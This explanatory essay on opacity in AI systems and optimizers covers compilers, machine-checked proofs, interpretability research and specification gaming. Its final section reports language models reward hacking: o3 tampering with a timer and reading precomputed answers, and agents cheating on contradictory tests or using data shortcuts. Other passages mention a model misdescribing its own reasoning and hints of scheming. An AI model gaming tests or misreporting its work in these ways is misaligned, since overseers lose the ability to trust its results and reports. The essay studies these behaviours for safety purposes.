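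The researchers tested 12 compilers on six such checks, and every compiler deleted at least one. A few did so even at the lowest level of optimization, so turning the optimizer off did not reliably protect the checks. They estimated that 40% of the 8,575 C and C++ packages in one version of the Debian operating system contained unstable code. Their tool for finding such code led developers to fix 160 bugs.

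The compilers had followed the standard, but programmers had misread it, and some found the results "baffling". Opacity made the mistake harder to notice, since hardly anyone checks a compiler's output for missing lines. But a proof that the compiler was correct would not have helped much. CompCert defines what happens when a whole number gets too large, so its theorem covers some checks that other compilers delete. It still treats the use of a null address as an error, so the theorem would not have covered the code in Linux.

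Unfamiliarity probably also contributed. A human assistant told to tidy up the program would have recognised the safety check and asked before removing it. A compiler applies only the language standard, regardless of why someone wrote a line. Programmers who know this can write the check differently, for instance by comparing `len` with the remaining space.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Mathematics offers a more extreme example of an output that people trust without following it. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to settle whether it is possible to colour every positive whole number red or blue without giving the same colour to all three numbers in any triple like 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5².

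Such a colouring is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. One can confirm the first part by checking every triple in a suitable colouring. Proving the second part is much harder because it requires ruling out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ ways to colour the numbers. The proof took up almost 200 terabytes, enough for about a hundred billion pages of text.

A simple program can check such a proof one line at a time. Suppose earlier lines have established that "5 is red or 12 is red" and that "5 is red or 12 is blue". The next line is "5 is red". To test it, the checker sets 5 to blue. Then 12 must be red by the first statement and blue by the second, which is impossible, so the checker accepts the line. Most of the proof consists of steps like this, and the proof ends in a contradiction that shows no colouring can work.

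Nobody learns from those 200 terabytes why the limit is 7,825. But we can be certain of the answer because of the checker, however strange the program that searched for the proof was.

AI systems now write proofs that people can check in this way. In September 2026, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of copies of its AI model Claude took 11 days to write the proof in Lean, a proof assistant similar to Coq. The proof is 13 million lines long, so a person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 15 months to finish it.

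The agents lost track of the work in their first attempts but succeeded with a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, says the platform organises mathematical statements into a tree linked by Lean proofs. About 7% of the substantive lines in the final proof came from the failed attempts.

A mathematician can trust this proof without reading most of it. She needs to know that Lean is reliable, that the theorem at the end is really Fermat's, and that the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to show. Anthropic used a program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* also reports that the proof has no steps left marked "sorry", Lean's word for an unfinished step.

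Human checking can be slower and less certain than machine checking. After Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, a reviewer took two months to ask the question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles took about a year to repair it.

Checking a proof is different from understanding it, though. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who was leading a human effort to do the same work, called Claude's proof an "extraordinary" achievement. But he also said we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Claude had followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, which mathematicians already accepted.

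### Proving the right statement

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short enough for most people to read, but even a short statement can contain a mistake. If someone accidentally limited n to whole numbers greater than 2 and less than 3, the theorem would be trivially true because no such numbers exist, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The risk is greater when experts find the statement itself hard to write down. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI produced a computer-checked proof meant to show that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined piece of mathematics. A committee of five outside experts reviewed it. By early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were checking whether the proof's definitions matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills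 Theory*, 2026).

In a later statement under the same title, Douglas and colleagues explain that the theorem OpenAI first offered as a test was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's work passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof relied on, which Lean does not check.

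Even a perfect proof of the first version of the theorem would not have justified the announcement. Douglas and colleagues conclude that for a problem like this, a computer can settle whether the proof is valid. The hard part is deciding whether the theorem is the one people were told about. Similarly, the programmers who lost their safety checks had written code that differed from what they meant.

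### When checking can replace understanding

Opacity does little harm when a specification captures what people want and they can check the output against it, in a way that demands little of their attention, before they rely on it. A computer may work for days on a 200-terabyte proof, but people need to read only the statement and trust a fairly simple checker.

A couple can use the same approach with a builder. They can't see the wiring once he has plastered over it, but an electrician can test every socket against the safety rules in an afternoon. The electrician has no rule for checking whether the couple will enjoy cooking in the new kitchen.

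Many tasks lack a good specification. If a council asks an AI system whether to close a swimming pool, a checker has no formal statement to compare the answer with. The council could check the system's figures for running costs, but it would still have to decide how much the pool matters to the people who swim there. For other tasks, people can write a specification but leave out something important, and a system may then satisfy it in a way they dislike.

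A clear specification is not enough if checking the result is slow or difficult. Someone who asks for the pension plan that will leave her with the most money at 67 has stated exactly what she wants, but she may have to wait thirty years to find out whether she got it. A Go program's task is also clear, and anyone can see who won a finished game, but nobody can easily check that a move in the middle of the game is the best one. This helps explain how KataGo's weakness could go unnoticed for years. An AI agent's plan for running a business could be even harder to check, because there may be no final result to judge it by.

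Csmith's tests are informative partly because a compiler has no goal that it could serve by behaving well only during tests. An AI agent might have such a goal, as Carlsmith warns, and if it did, good test results would be weaker evidence. A valid proof, by contrast, remains valid whatever its author wanted. But an AI system that gained from having its proofs accepted would also gain from finding a fault in the checker or a loophole in the statement being proved, so people would need to examine both more carefully than they would for a compiler.

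An overseer can often divide a task so that part of it can be checked. If an AI agent reorganises a company's files, a short program can confirm that it has not lost or altered any of them. The staff have to judge whether they can find what they need, and that may take several weeks. If a decision can't wait that long, the overseer has to judge the agent's reasons or look inside the system that produced them.

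## Opacity and strangeness inside neural networks

Yudkowsky distinguishes between seeing what a neural network computes, which takes better tools, and understanding it, which may take better concepts. Researchers have analyzed one small network thoroughly enough to do both, even though it adds numbers in a way few people would think of.

### Adding numbers by turning them into angles

The network does addition modulo p, meaning it adds two whole numbers below p and subtracts p if the total is p or more. Days of the week work this way, with p = 7. If Monday is day 1, four days after Friday (day 5) is Tuesday (day 2), so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7.

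In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. A person might count up, or add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The researchers worked out from the network's weights that it instead turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

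With p = 7, the numbers from 0 to 6 are evenly spaced around a circle, 360 ÷ 7 or about 51.4 degrees apart. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Adding these angles gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. A full turn has the same effect as subtracting 7, so no separate subtraction step is needed.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It has to combine these values, using a formula from school trigonometry:

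cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

For 5 and 4, this gives:

(−0.223 × −0.901) − (−0.975 × −0.434) ≈ −0.22

That is the cosine of 102.9°. A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

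In this example the right answer scores far higher than the others, but with 113 numbers on the circle some wrong answers would score almost as high. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the other four. On the first circle alone, an answer that was wrong by 8 would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the same wrong answer only about 1.4.

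Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. They replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 middle-layer neurons with values from their formulas, and its accuracy did not change. The network's error grew much larger when they removed any one of the five frequencies from its output, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five.

Looking inside the network also revealed progress that ordinary tests had missed. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised them but did badly on the rest until about the 10,000th pass through the data, when it quite suddenly learned to do those too. The rotation method had been forming since about the 1,400th pass, though test scores showed almost no progress for most of that time.

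This took a lot of manual work on a tiny network with one task. It also depended on mathematics that people already had. Someone without the idea of a cosine could have studied the same weights and noticed only that the numbers rose and fell regularly.

### How language models add

Language models seem to have learned something similar from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three mid-sized models add numbers from 0 to 99. Each model represents the numbers roughly along a helix, or spiral. One part of the representation rises steadily with the number, while the rest goes around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A number's position on the circle that repeats every 10 depends on its last digit.

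To test whether the models used this helix, the researchers ran one of them on sums such as 20 + 7 and replaced its internal activity for 20 with their formula's values for another number, such as 36. If the formula was right, the model should then favour 43. For addition, the replacement had up to about 86% of the effect of inserting the model's real activity for 36.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotation, but could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. Their formula also worked less well for multiplication and simple equations. Other researchers had argued that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that rotation may be only one of several methods a model uses.

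*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates that the total is near 92. Another works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. They found no sign of this process inside it. They think the model learned to describe addition from descriptions in its training text, but learned to do addition separately. An overseer who believed the description would have a familiar but wrong picture of the model. The UK AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening, and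 that the reasoning recent models write out is becoming a less complete guide to what they compute.

The actual method isn't hard to follow once described, and the researchers could use what they had learned to change the model's predictions. They found that the part that handles 6 + 9 was also active when the model predicted the publication year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When they replaced this part with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

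### Readable features

Reading a language model is harder than reading Nanda and colleagues' network, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a common way round the problem. A second network learns to rewrite the model's activity h as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list:

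h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, or "feature", and each z measures how strongly that feature is present. Training keeps nearly all the z values at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Many features match human concepts. Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for Texas when it completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the processing used features for smallness and oppositeness that were shared across the three languages, and separate features determined the language of the answer.

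The researchers changed the features and got the answers they expected, which is good evidence that some of the model's concepts are humanlike but weaker evidence about the rest of the model. Carlsmith warns of "serious selection effects" in such evidence, since researchers are more likely to find and report the parts they can read. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

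The other three quarters may contain strange concepts, or ordinary ones that the method can't show. The method does not explain, for example, how the model selects which earlier words to take information from. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) predicts that some features will not correspond to any human concept, but nobody knows how many.

The features also come from a substitute network that only approximates the original. Barez and colleagues point out that the substitute may contain features the original lacks, or miss some that the original has. The original may therefore be deceptive even if researchers find no sign of deception in the substitute. The features' names are also partly a matter of choice. A feature that researchers call a "borzoi detector" might respond to any thin dog with a long nose.

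### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, who worked on the Anthropic study, suggested years earlier that models' concepts would first become easier to understand and then harder. Evan Hubinger described the idea in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), when Olah was leading a research team at OpenAI. Hubinger calls the account his own interpretation of what Olah thought.

Very simple models are easy to understand. A formula that predicts a flat's price from its floor area, for example, has one number for the price per square metre. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they are too small to represent the concepts they need, so they use muddled ones. A small image network might use the same feature for dogs and brown carpets. Olah expected concepts to become clearer as models grew, until the models reached roughly human level. Beyond that, he thought the concepts would stay clear but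 become "quite alien". A medical model might recognise a precise group of patients that no doctor had a name for.

If Olah was right, overseers will mainly need better tools until models reach about human level, and better concepts after that. As evidence, he noted that InceptionV1, an image network, has more readable features than AlexNet, an older and less capable one.

Some newer evidence supports the idea that concepts become clearer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model the same paragraphs in different languages. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The overlap was greater in the larger model, especially between languages with different alphabets. This suggests that larger models rely more on meaning and less on particular words. But a feature that responds to the same thing in three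 languages can still be hard to name.

Most of the evidence about systems above human level comes from chess, where AlphaZero had concepts that four grandmasters could only partly learn. That fits the conjecture, but chess is a narrow domain and AlphaZero did not learn from human games. A language model might keep more human concepts as it improves because it is first trained on human writing.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) tests how readability changes with size, using models whose training computing power varies by a factor of about a thousand. Because its interpretable models have to use representations that people can understand, they can show whether developers can keep a model readable as it grows, but not which concepts an ordinary model would form.

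The conjecture is difficult to test on the largest ordinary models because current methods are hard to use on them, as Barez and colleagues report. If a method found fewer readable features in a larger model, the concepts might have become stranger or the method might work less well. "Human level" is also not a single point. A model that beats experts at one task and fails at an easier one might have unfamiliar concepts in one subject and muddled ones in another.

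Hubinger doubts that models have to become harder to read once they pass human level. He thinks people who expect this may be assuming that a person must read the model without help. In his view, an overseer with AI assistance might be able to keep up. The overseer would then have to trust the assistant's account of concepts she could not check alone.

### Whether networks converge on the same concepts

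Models might also form humanlike concepts because there are only a few good ways to describe the world. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. One sign is that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar. For example, a model trained only on text about lions, cats and buses might place cats nearer to lions than to buses, and so might a model trained only on pictures of them.

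Networks could become more like one another without becoming more like people. People live in the same world, so their concepts might also be close to the ones networks share, but according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues discuss agreement with human brains only briefly.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Larger networks represent each item with more numbers, which raises many similarity scores by chance. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report only the score for the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match tends to score higher for the larger networks even if they have nothing in common.

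To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that the caption of a cat photograph might be compared with a picture of a bus. Any similarity between the shuffled items had to be due to chance, so they counted only scores above that level. The overall convergence then largely disappeared.

The networks still matched on which items were nearest neighbours, though not on how far apart those neighbours were. Chance affects comparisons of neighbours less. If each of 1,001 items has 10 neighbours, unrelated networks will share an average of 1% of them (10 ÷ 1,000), whatever the networks' size. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) similarly notes that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only when researchers compare neighbours.

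Barez and colleagues consider the evidence for shared internal representations fragile. They find better support for the claim that networks learn similar algorithms, such as the rotation method for addition, even when they store the information differently.

Even a reliable similarity score wouldn't show what a network's concepts mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this with the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Suppose every boat in a network's training photographs is on water. The network might have a concept of boats, or of anything large that floats. Both concepts would produce identical scores on those photographs, and would differ only when the network was shown a boat on a trailer. Agreement on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that a network will match human judgements under new conditions.

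### Signs of strange concepts

Doctored pictures that fool image networks but not people reveal a difference of this kind. A network can agree with people about which ordinary pictures are similar and still disagree with them about doctored ones.

A 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues is harder to make sense of. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told one language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained a second model on the numbers, which contained no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes talked enthusiastically about cats.

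Cloud and colleagues found this effect, which they call subliminal learning, reliably in versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a smaller open model. Someone checking the training data would have seen only numbers. If a model can pass on a liking for cats in this way, it might also pass on a trait that matters more, such as a tendency to deceive.

The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, an inexpensive form of training that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is right, the effect may have more to do with how developers train models than with how models think. The paper also notes that OpenAI does not publish details of the training procedure that Cloud and colleagues used, so it is unclear how far this explanation applies to OpenAI's models.

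Carlsmith thinks people often take a model's bizarre behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is alien, but don't take sensible behaviour in new situations as evidence that it isn't. He thinks models generalise fairly well overall, although some of the reasoning that models wrote during tests for scheming gave him a "fairly creepy" impression of an alien mind.

Current evidence suggests that language models share many human concepts about common subjects, at least in the parts researchers can read. Their methods are often less humanlike than their concepts, for example when they add numbers. The largest uncertainty is about the parts nobody has read, and the readable parts are a poor guide to those because they are not a random sample.

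### Better tools and better concepts

For most of these findings, better tools should come first. An overseer can't tell whether a concept is strange until she can see it, so she needs tools that explain the three quarters of cases that Lindsey and colleagues' method did not. Tools also help when a model describes its own processing incorrectly. Rough estimates and last digits are already familiar ideas, but an overseer has to look inside the model to find out that it uses them.

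It is less clear whether today's tools are good enough to help with control. Barez and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a model's internal activity to detect deceptive behaviour that standard tests had missed. They also cite a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in other situations. The agents did no better with tools for reading the model's internal activity than with its transcripts alone.

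Better concepts matter more when people can see a pattern but not what it means, as with Cloud and colleagues' lists of numbers. Every number was visible, so showing the data more clearly would not have helped. An overseer would need to know what to look for. Until someone works that out, she is safer not training a model on data from another model she distrusts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose that people and machines develop new words for concepts they do not yet share. Some of these words would teach a model exactly what people mean, and others would name concepts that people need to learn from the model. As a first test, the researchers created one word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes its answers more varied.

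People already understand length and variety, so these tests involve teaching human concepts to a machine. Learning a machine's concepts is probably harder, as the grandmasters found with AlphaZero. But a word can be useful for control even if nobody knows what it does inside the model. A user who wants shorter answers only needs the word to work reliably, including on questions the researchers never tried.

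## Optimizers that satisfy the wrong objective

In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig devised the simplex method, a procedure for solving linear programs. A linear program makes one total as large or as small as possible while keeping other totals within limits. Dantzig already understood every step of the calculation behind his diet, so better tools for reading a system would not have helped him with it.

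### A diet of vinegar

The first large test of the simplex method was to find the cheapest adequate diet. Using data from the economist George Stigler, nine clerks with desk calculators chose from 77 foods to meet nine nutritional requirements. The work took about 120 person-days and produced a diet costing $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than Stigler's estimate.

In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight, and he decided to let a computer choose his meals. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his account of what happened, from a 1990 essay called "The Diet Problem". He entered data on more than 500 foods and set a limit of 1,500 calories a day. Because he disliked being hungry, he looked for the diet that would make him feel fullest, and measured fullness by the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it.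 In outline, the problem was:

maximise d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + …

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ≤ 1,500, with enough of every nutrient and no negative amounts

Here x is the amount of each food, d is its dry weight per unit and c is its calories per unit.

The first menu was odd but edible, except for 500 gallons of vinegar. The data listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so every gallon counted as filling. The data presumably also gave vinegar almost no calories, since the calorie limit did not rule it out.

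Dantzig removed vinegar from the list. The next menu included 200 bouillon cubes a day. He tried four in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out.

The cubes scored well because the program favoured foods with a lot of dry weight per calorie. Bouillon is largely salt, which has weight but no water or calories. If a cube has 4 grams of dry matter and 5 calories, it provides 0.8 grams per calorie, while a slice of bread with 20 grams and 80 calories provides only 0.25. In a linear program, the 200th cube also adds as much to the score as the first, so the program keeps adding cubes until it reaches a limit.

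The nutritional requirements Dantzig used set no limit on salt. When he asked his doctor why, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig set a limit of three bouillon cubes a day, which he recalled as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming. The program's next menu called for two pounds of bran a day, and after he limited bran, it called for two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead. His wife, Anne, then took some good ideas from the menus and put him on a diet she devised, and he lost 22 pounds.

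The program's lack of ordinary human knowledge about food did matter, since a cook would never have suggested the vinegar. But the mistakes came from a missing limit and a wrong number in the data, not from strange reasoning, so Dantzig would not have found them by studying the calculation. They did little harm because he and Anne read each menu before dinner.

### Searching by trial and selection

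Evolutionary search can produce similar surprises with designs that people understand much less well. A computer copies candidate designs with small random changes, scores each one, and builds the next generation mainly from those that score highest. People choose the scoring rule, called a fitness function, but not the design.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who had used this method. One concerns GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it to pass as many tests as possible. When researchers used it on a faulty sorting program, their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. This version passed the tests without sorting anything, much as a compiler follows the letter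 of the C standard when it deletes a safety check.

In another experiment, the tests compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the tests then gave every candidate full marks.

Robert Feldt used evolutionary search in 1997 to design software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. A simulation scored each design partly on how little force it put on the aircraft and the pilot. Designs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero.

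Once researchers had seen the loophole, they could usually correct the scoring rule and get useful results from the search. But some gave up first, including a group of physicists who wanted a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, got a result that broke a different law of physics, and ended the collaboration.

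Charles Ofria's experiment is more worrying for anyone who relies on tests. He was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop mutations from making them copy faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. The copying rates in the main system rose anyway.

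Ofria had used the same inputs in every test. Organisms that stopped copying when they received those inputs survived the test and then copied quickly in the main system. He changed the test inputs to match normal conditions, but some organisms still had a fair chance of passing because they now performed the tasks that sped up copying only part of the time. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

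These organisms had no concept of a test and no intention to deceive anyone. Ofria's rule for deleting them was enough to produce different behavior when he tested them. So a system that people have repeatedly selected for passing a test can pass it misleadingly without humanlike cunning or any goal at all.

Researchers sent in 90 stories, and Lehman and colleagues chose which to include based on how surprising they were, so the collection can't show how often evolutionary search goes wrong.

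### A circuit that depended on its chip

A design can also meet its objective perfectly in testing but fail under other conditions. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used evolutionary search to design a circuit on a chip whose cells a computer can connect in different ways. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 0 volts for one and 5 volts for the other. It could use 100 cells and no clock. Many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell reacts within five billionths of a second, while one cycle of even the faster tone lasts about 20,000 times as long.

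The computer loaded each of 50 candidate designs onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, and compared its average output for the two frequencies. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to work perfectly. The experiment took two to three weeks.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether the output got worse. Only 32 of the 100 made a difference. A few of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit became less reliable when he held them constant. He suggested they influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic effects. Later analysis explained how most of the circuit worked, but not how it registered the length of a pulse.

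The chip's temperature varied over a range of about 10 °C around 31 °C during the search, and the finished circuit worked throughout that range. At 43 °C and 23.5 °C, its output sometimes flickered to the wrong voltage. When Thompson moved the design to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another 100 generations of search restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on a different chip of the same model.

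A more recent circuit fared much worse. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved it to pulse at a set frequency, then loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. Two produced no output, and the third pulsed at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised its frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. After the researchers cooled the chip to 7 °C, it produced no output until it warmed up several minutes later.

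Whitley and colleagues also designed a simple pulsing circuit by hand, which ran on all four chips at frequencies within 6% of one another. The comparison with the evolved circuit is rough, because the hand-made circuit did not have to hit a target frequency and the evolved one was unsteady even on its own chip.

Both evolved circuits support the worry that a solution nobody understands may fail when conditions change, but the immediate cause of their failures was narrow testing. Each search scored its designs on a single chip in one laboratory, so it could not reject designs that depended on that chip. An engineer who understood the circuit could have predicted what it depended on, while Thompson had to find out by putting a light bulb next to it and opening the windows.

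Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, though he accepted that this couldn't cover every combination of conditions. The later analysis only partly explained his circuit, but it also helped by showing that every pulse returned the circuit to a fixed state, which made errors unlikely to build up over months of use.

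### The mathematics of a flawed measure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. The simplest version applies even if nobody cheats. Suppose a couple choose a builder by his online rating. Let V be how good he really is, E the error in the rating and U the rating itself, all measured from the average:

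U = V + E

If V and E are independent and normally distributed, the average value of V among builders with a rating of u is:

u × var(V) ÷ (var(V) + var(E))

The variance, var, measures how widely a quantity is spread. The formula follows from a standard result for normal distributions: when U equals u, the average of V is u × cov(V, U) / var(U), where cov is the covariance. Because the error is independent of V, cov(V, U) equals var(V).

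If quality and error have equal variances, a builder who scores 4 has a true quality of 2 on average. The other 2 points are luck, such as a few unusually generous customers. If the error has three times the variance of quality, his true quality is only 1 on average. The couple should still choose the builder with the highest rating, but they should expect him to be worse than his rating.

The outcome is worse when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so that only about one builder in 3.5 million is at least 5 points better than average. If one in 10,000 has bought fake reviews worth 10 points, a builder with a rating of 10 is almost certainly an ordinary one with fake reviews, and the couple would do about as well by picking a name at random.

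*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this for selection that accepts only options scoring above a threshold t. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as t rises, the average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. If the error instead has a very light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options keeps rising with t. "Catastrophic" here means that the benefit of selection disappears. The companion post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains that it doesn't mean the result is a disaster.

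Developers often train language models to score highly on a learned measure of what people prefer. To limit the damage from errors in this measure, they penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty may not help if the error has a heavy tail. A model could answer exactly as before almost every time and very rarely give an answer with a huge, mistaken score. If one answer in a million scored 100 million, it would add 100 to the average without making the model more useful. Scores from the two measures that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared light-tailed, so this may not be a problem for current measures.

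They also say that the assumption of independence probably fails in practice, and Dantzig's diet shows how badly it can fail. Dry weight is a reasonable guide to how filling an ordinary dinner is, but the program could propose any quantity of any food, including quantities for which dry weight had nothing to do with a good meal. Its top-scoring diet would have been deadly, which is far worse than the formula for the builders would predict. A more powerful search can reach more of these extreme options, so a measure that works well with a weak optimizer may fail with a strong one.

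### Optimizers that people rely on every day

Many optimizers nevertheless run for years with little trouble. Airlines use them to assign aircraft and crews to flights, and grid operators use them to decide which power stations should run. These programs solve far larger problems than Dantzig's, and nobody follows the whole calculation.

Optimizers produce usable plans largely because people specify limits the plans must respect. Suppose a town needs 150 megawatts of power. A distant power station can supply all of it at £20 per megawatt-hour, and a local one charges £50. A program that only minimised cost would take all 150 megawatts from the distant station, even if the line to the town could carry only 100. Once engineers add the line's capacity as a limit, the program takes 100 megawatts from the distant station and 50 from the local one. Operators generally also require a plan that would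 maintain the power supply if any single line or large power station failed. Airlines likewise have rules about how long a crew may work and how much rest it needs.

People could refine these limits over decades because they solve nearly the same problem every day. If planners dislike today's schedule, they can add a limit before tomorrow's. Dantzig likewise added limits between dinners. This method works only when mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice, so it would not suit a system whose first serious mistake was irreversible.

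Review also catches errors that the limits miss. Airline staff can review a crew schedule well before anyone flies it. On a power grid, computers may adjust the output of power stations every few minutes, too often for a person to approve each change. Operators therefore also rely on protective equipment that disconnects an overloaded line regardless of the optimizer's output.

Unusual conditions can still overwhelm these arrangements. In December 2022, a winter storm left so many of Southwest Airlines' crews in the wrong places that its software and staff could not reassign them fast enough. The airline cancelled more than 16,000 flights.

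### Language models and flawed tests

Language models also exploit flawed measures, which researchers call reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's model o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one set of software tasks. It did so more than 43 times as often on another set, perhaps because it could see the whole scoring program. When asked to write a fast piece of code in one task, o3 instead wrote code that interfered with the timer and found the answer the scoring program had already calculated.

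METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that when researchers asked o3 whether a plan to cheat on a task followed the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. Unlike Dantzig's diet program, which had no information about how much salt a person can eat, o3 could state what its user wanted, but it still didn't do it. A humanlike grasp of an instruction is therefore not enough to make a system follow it. METR knew of only one human tester who had cheated in a similar way, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

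How often models exploit a flaw depends heavily on the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on large software projects but only 2.9% of a set of shorter problems. On a harsher version of the shorter problems, its cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when the instructions told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Letting it flag a problem for a person reduced the rate from 54% to 9% on one set of software-project tasks.

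Telling AI agents not to take shortcuts does not always work well. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on prediction tasks whose data contained an optional shortcut. In one task, the same users appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a user's past results instead of learning a general rule. Such shortcuts raised the public score but failed on new data. The agents used them in 57.1% of runs, and warning them against this lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

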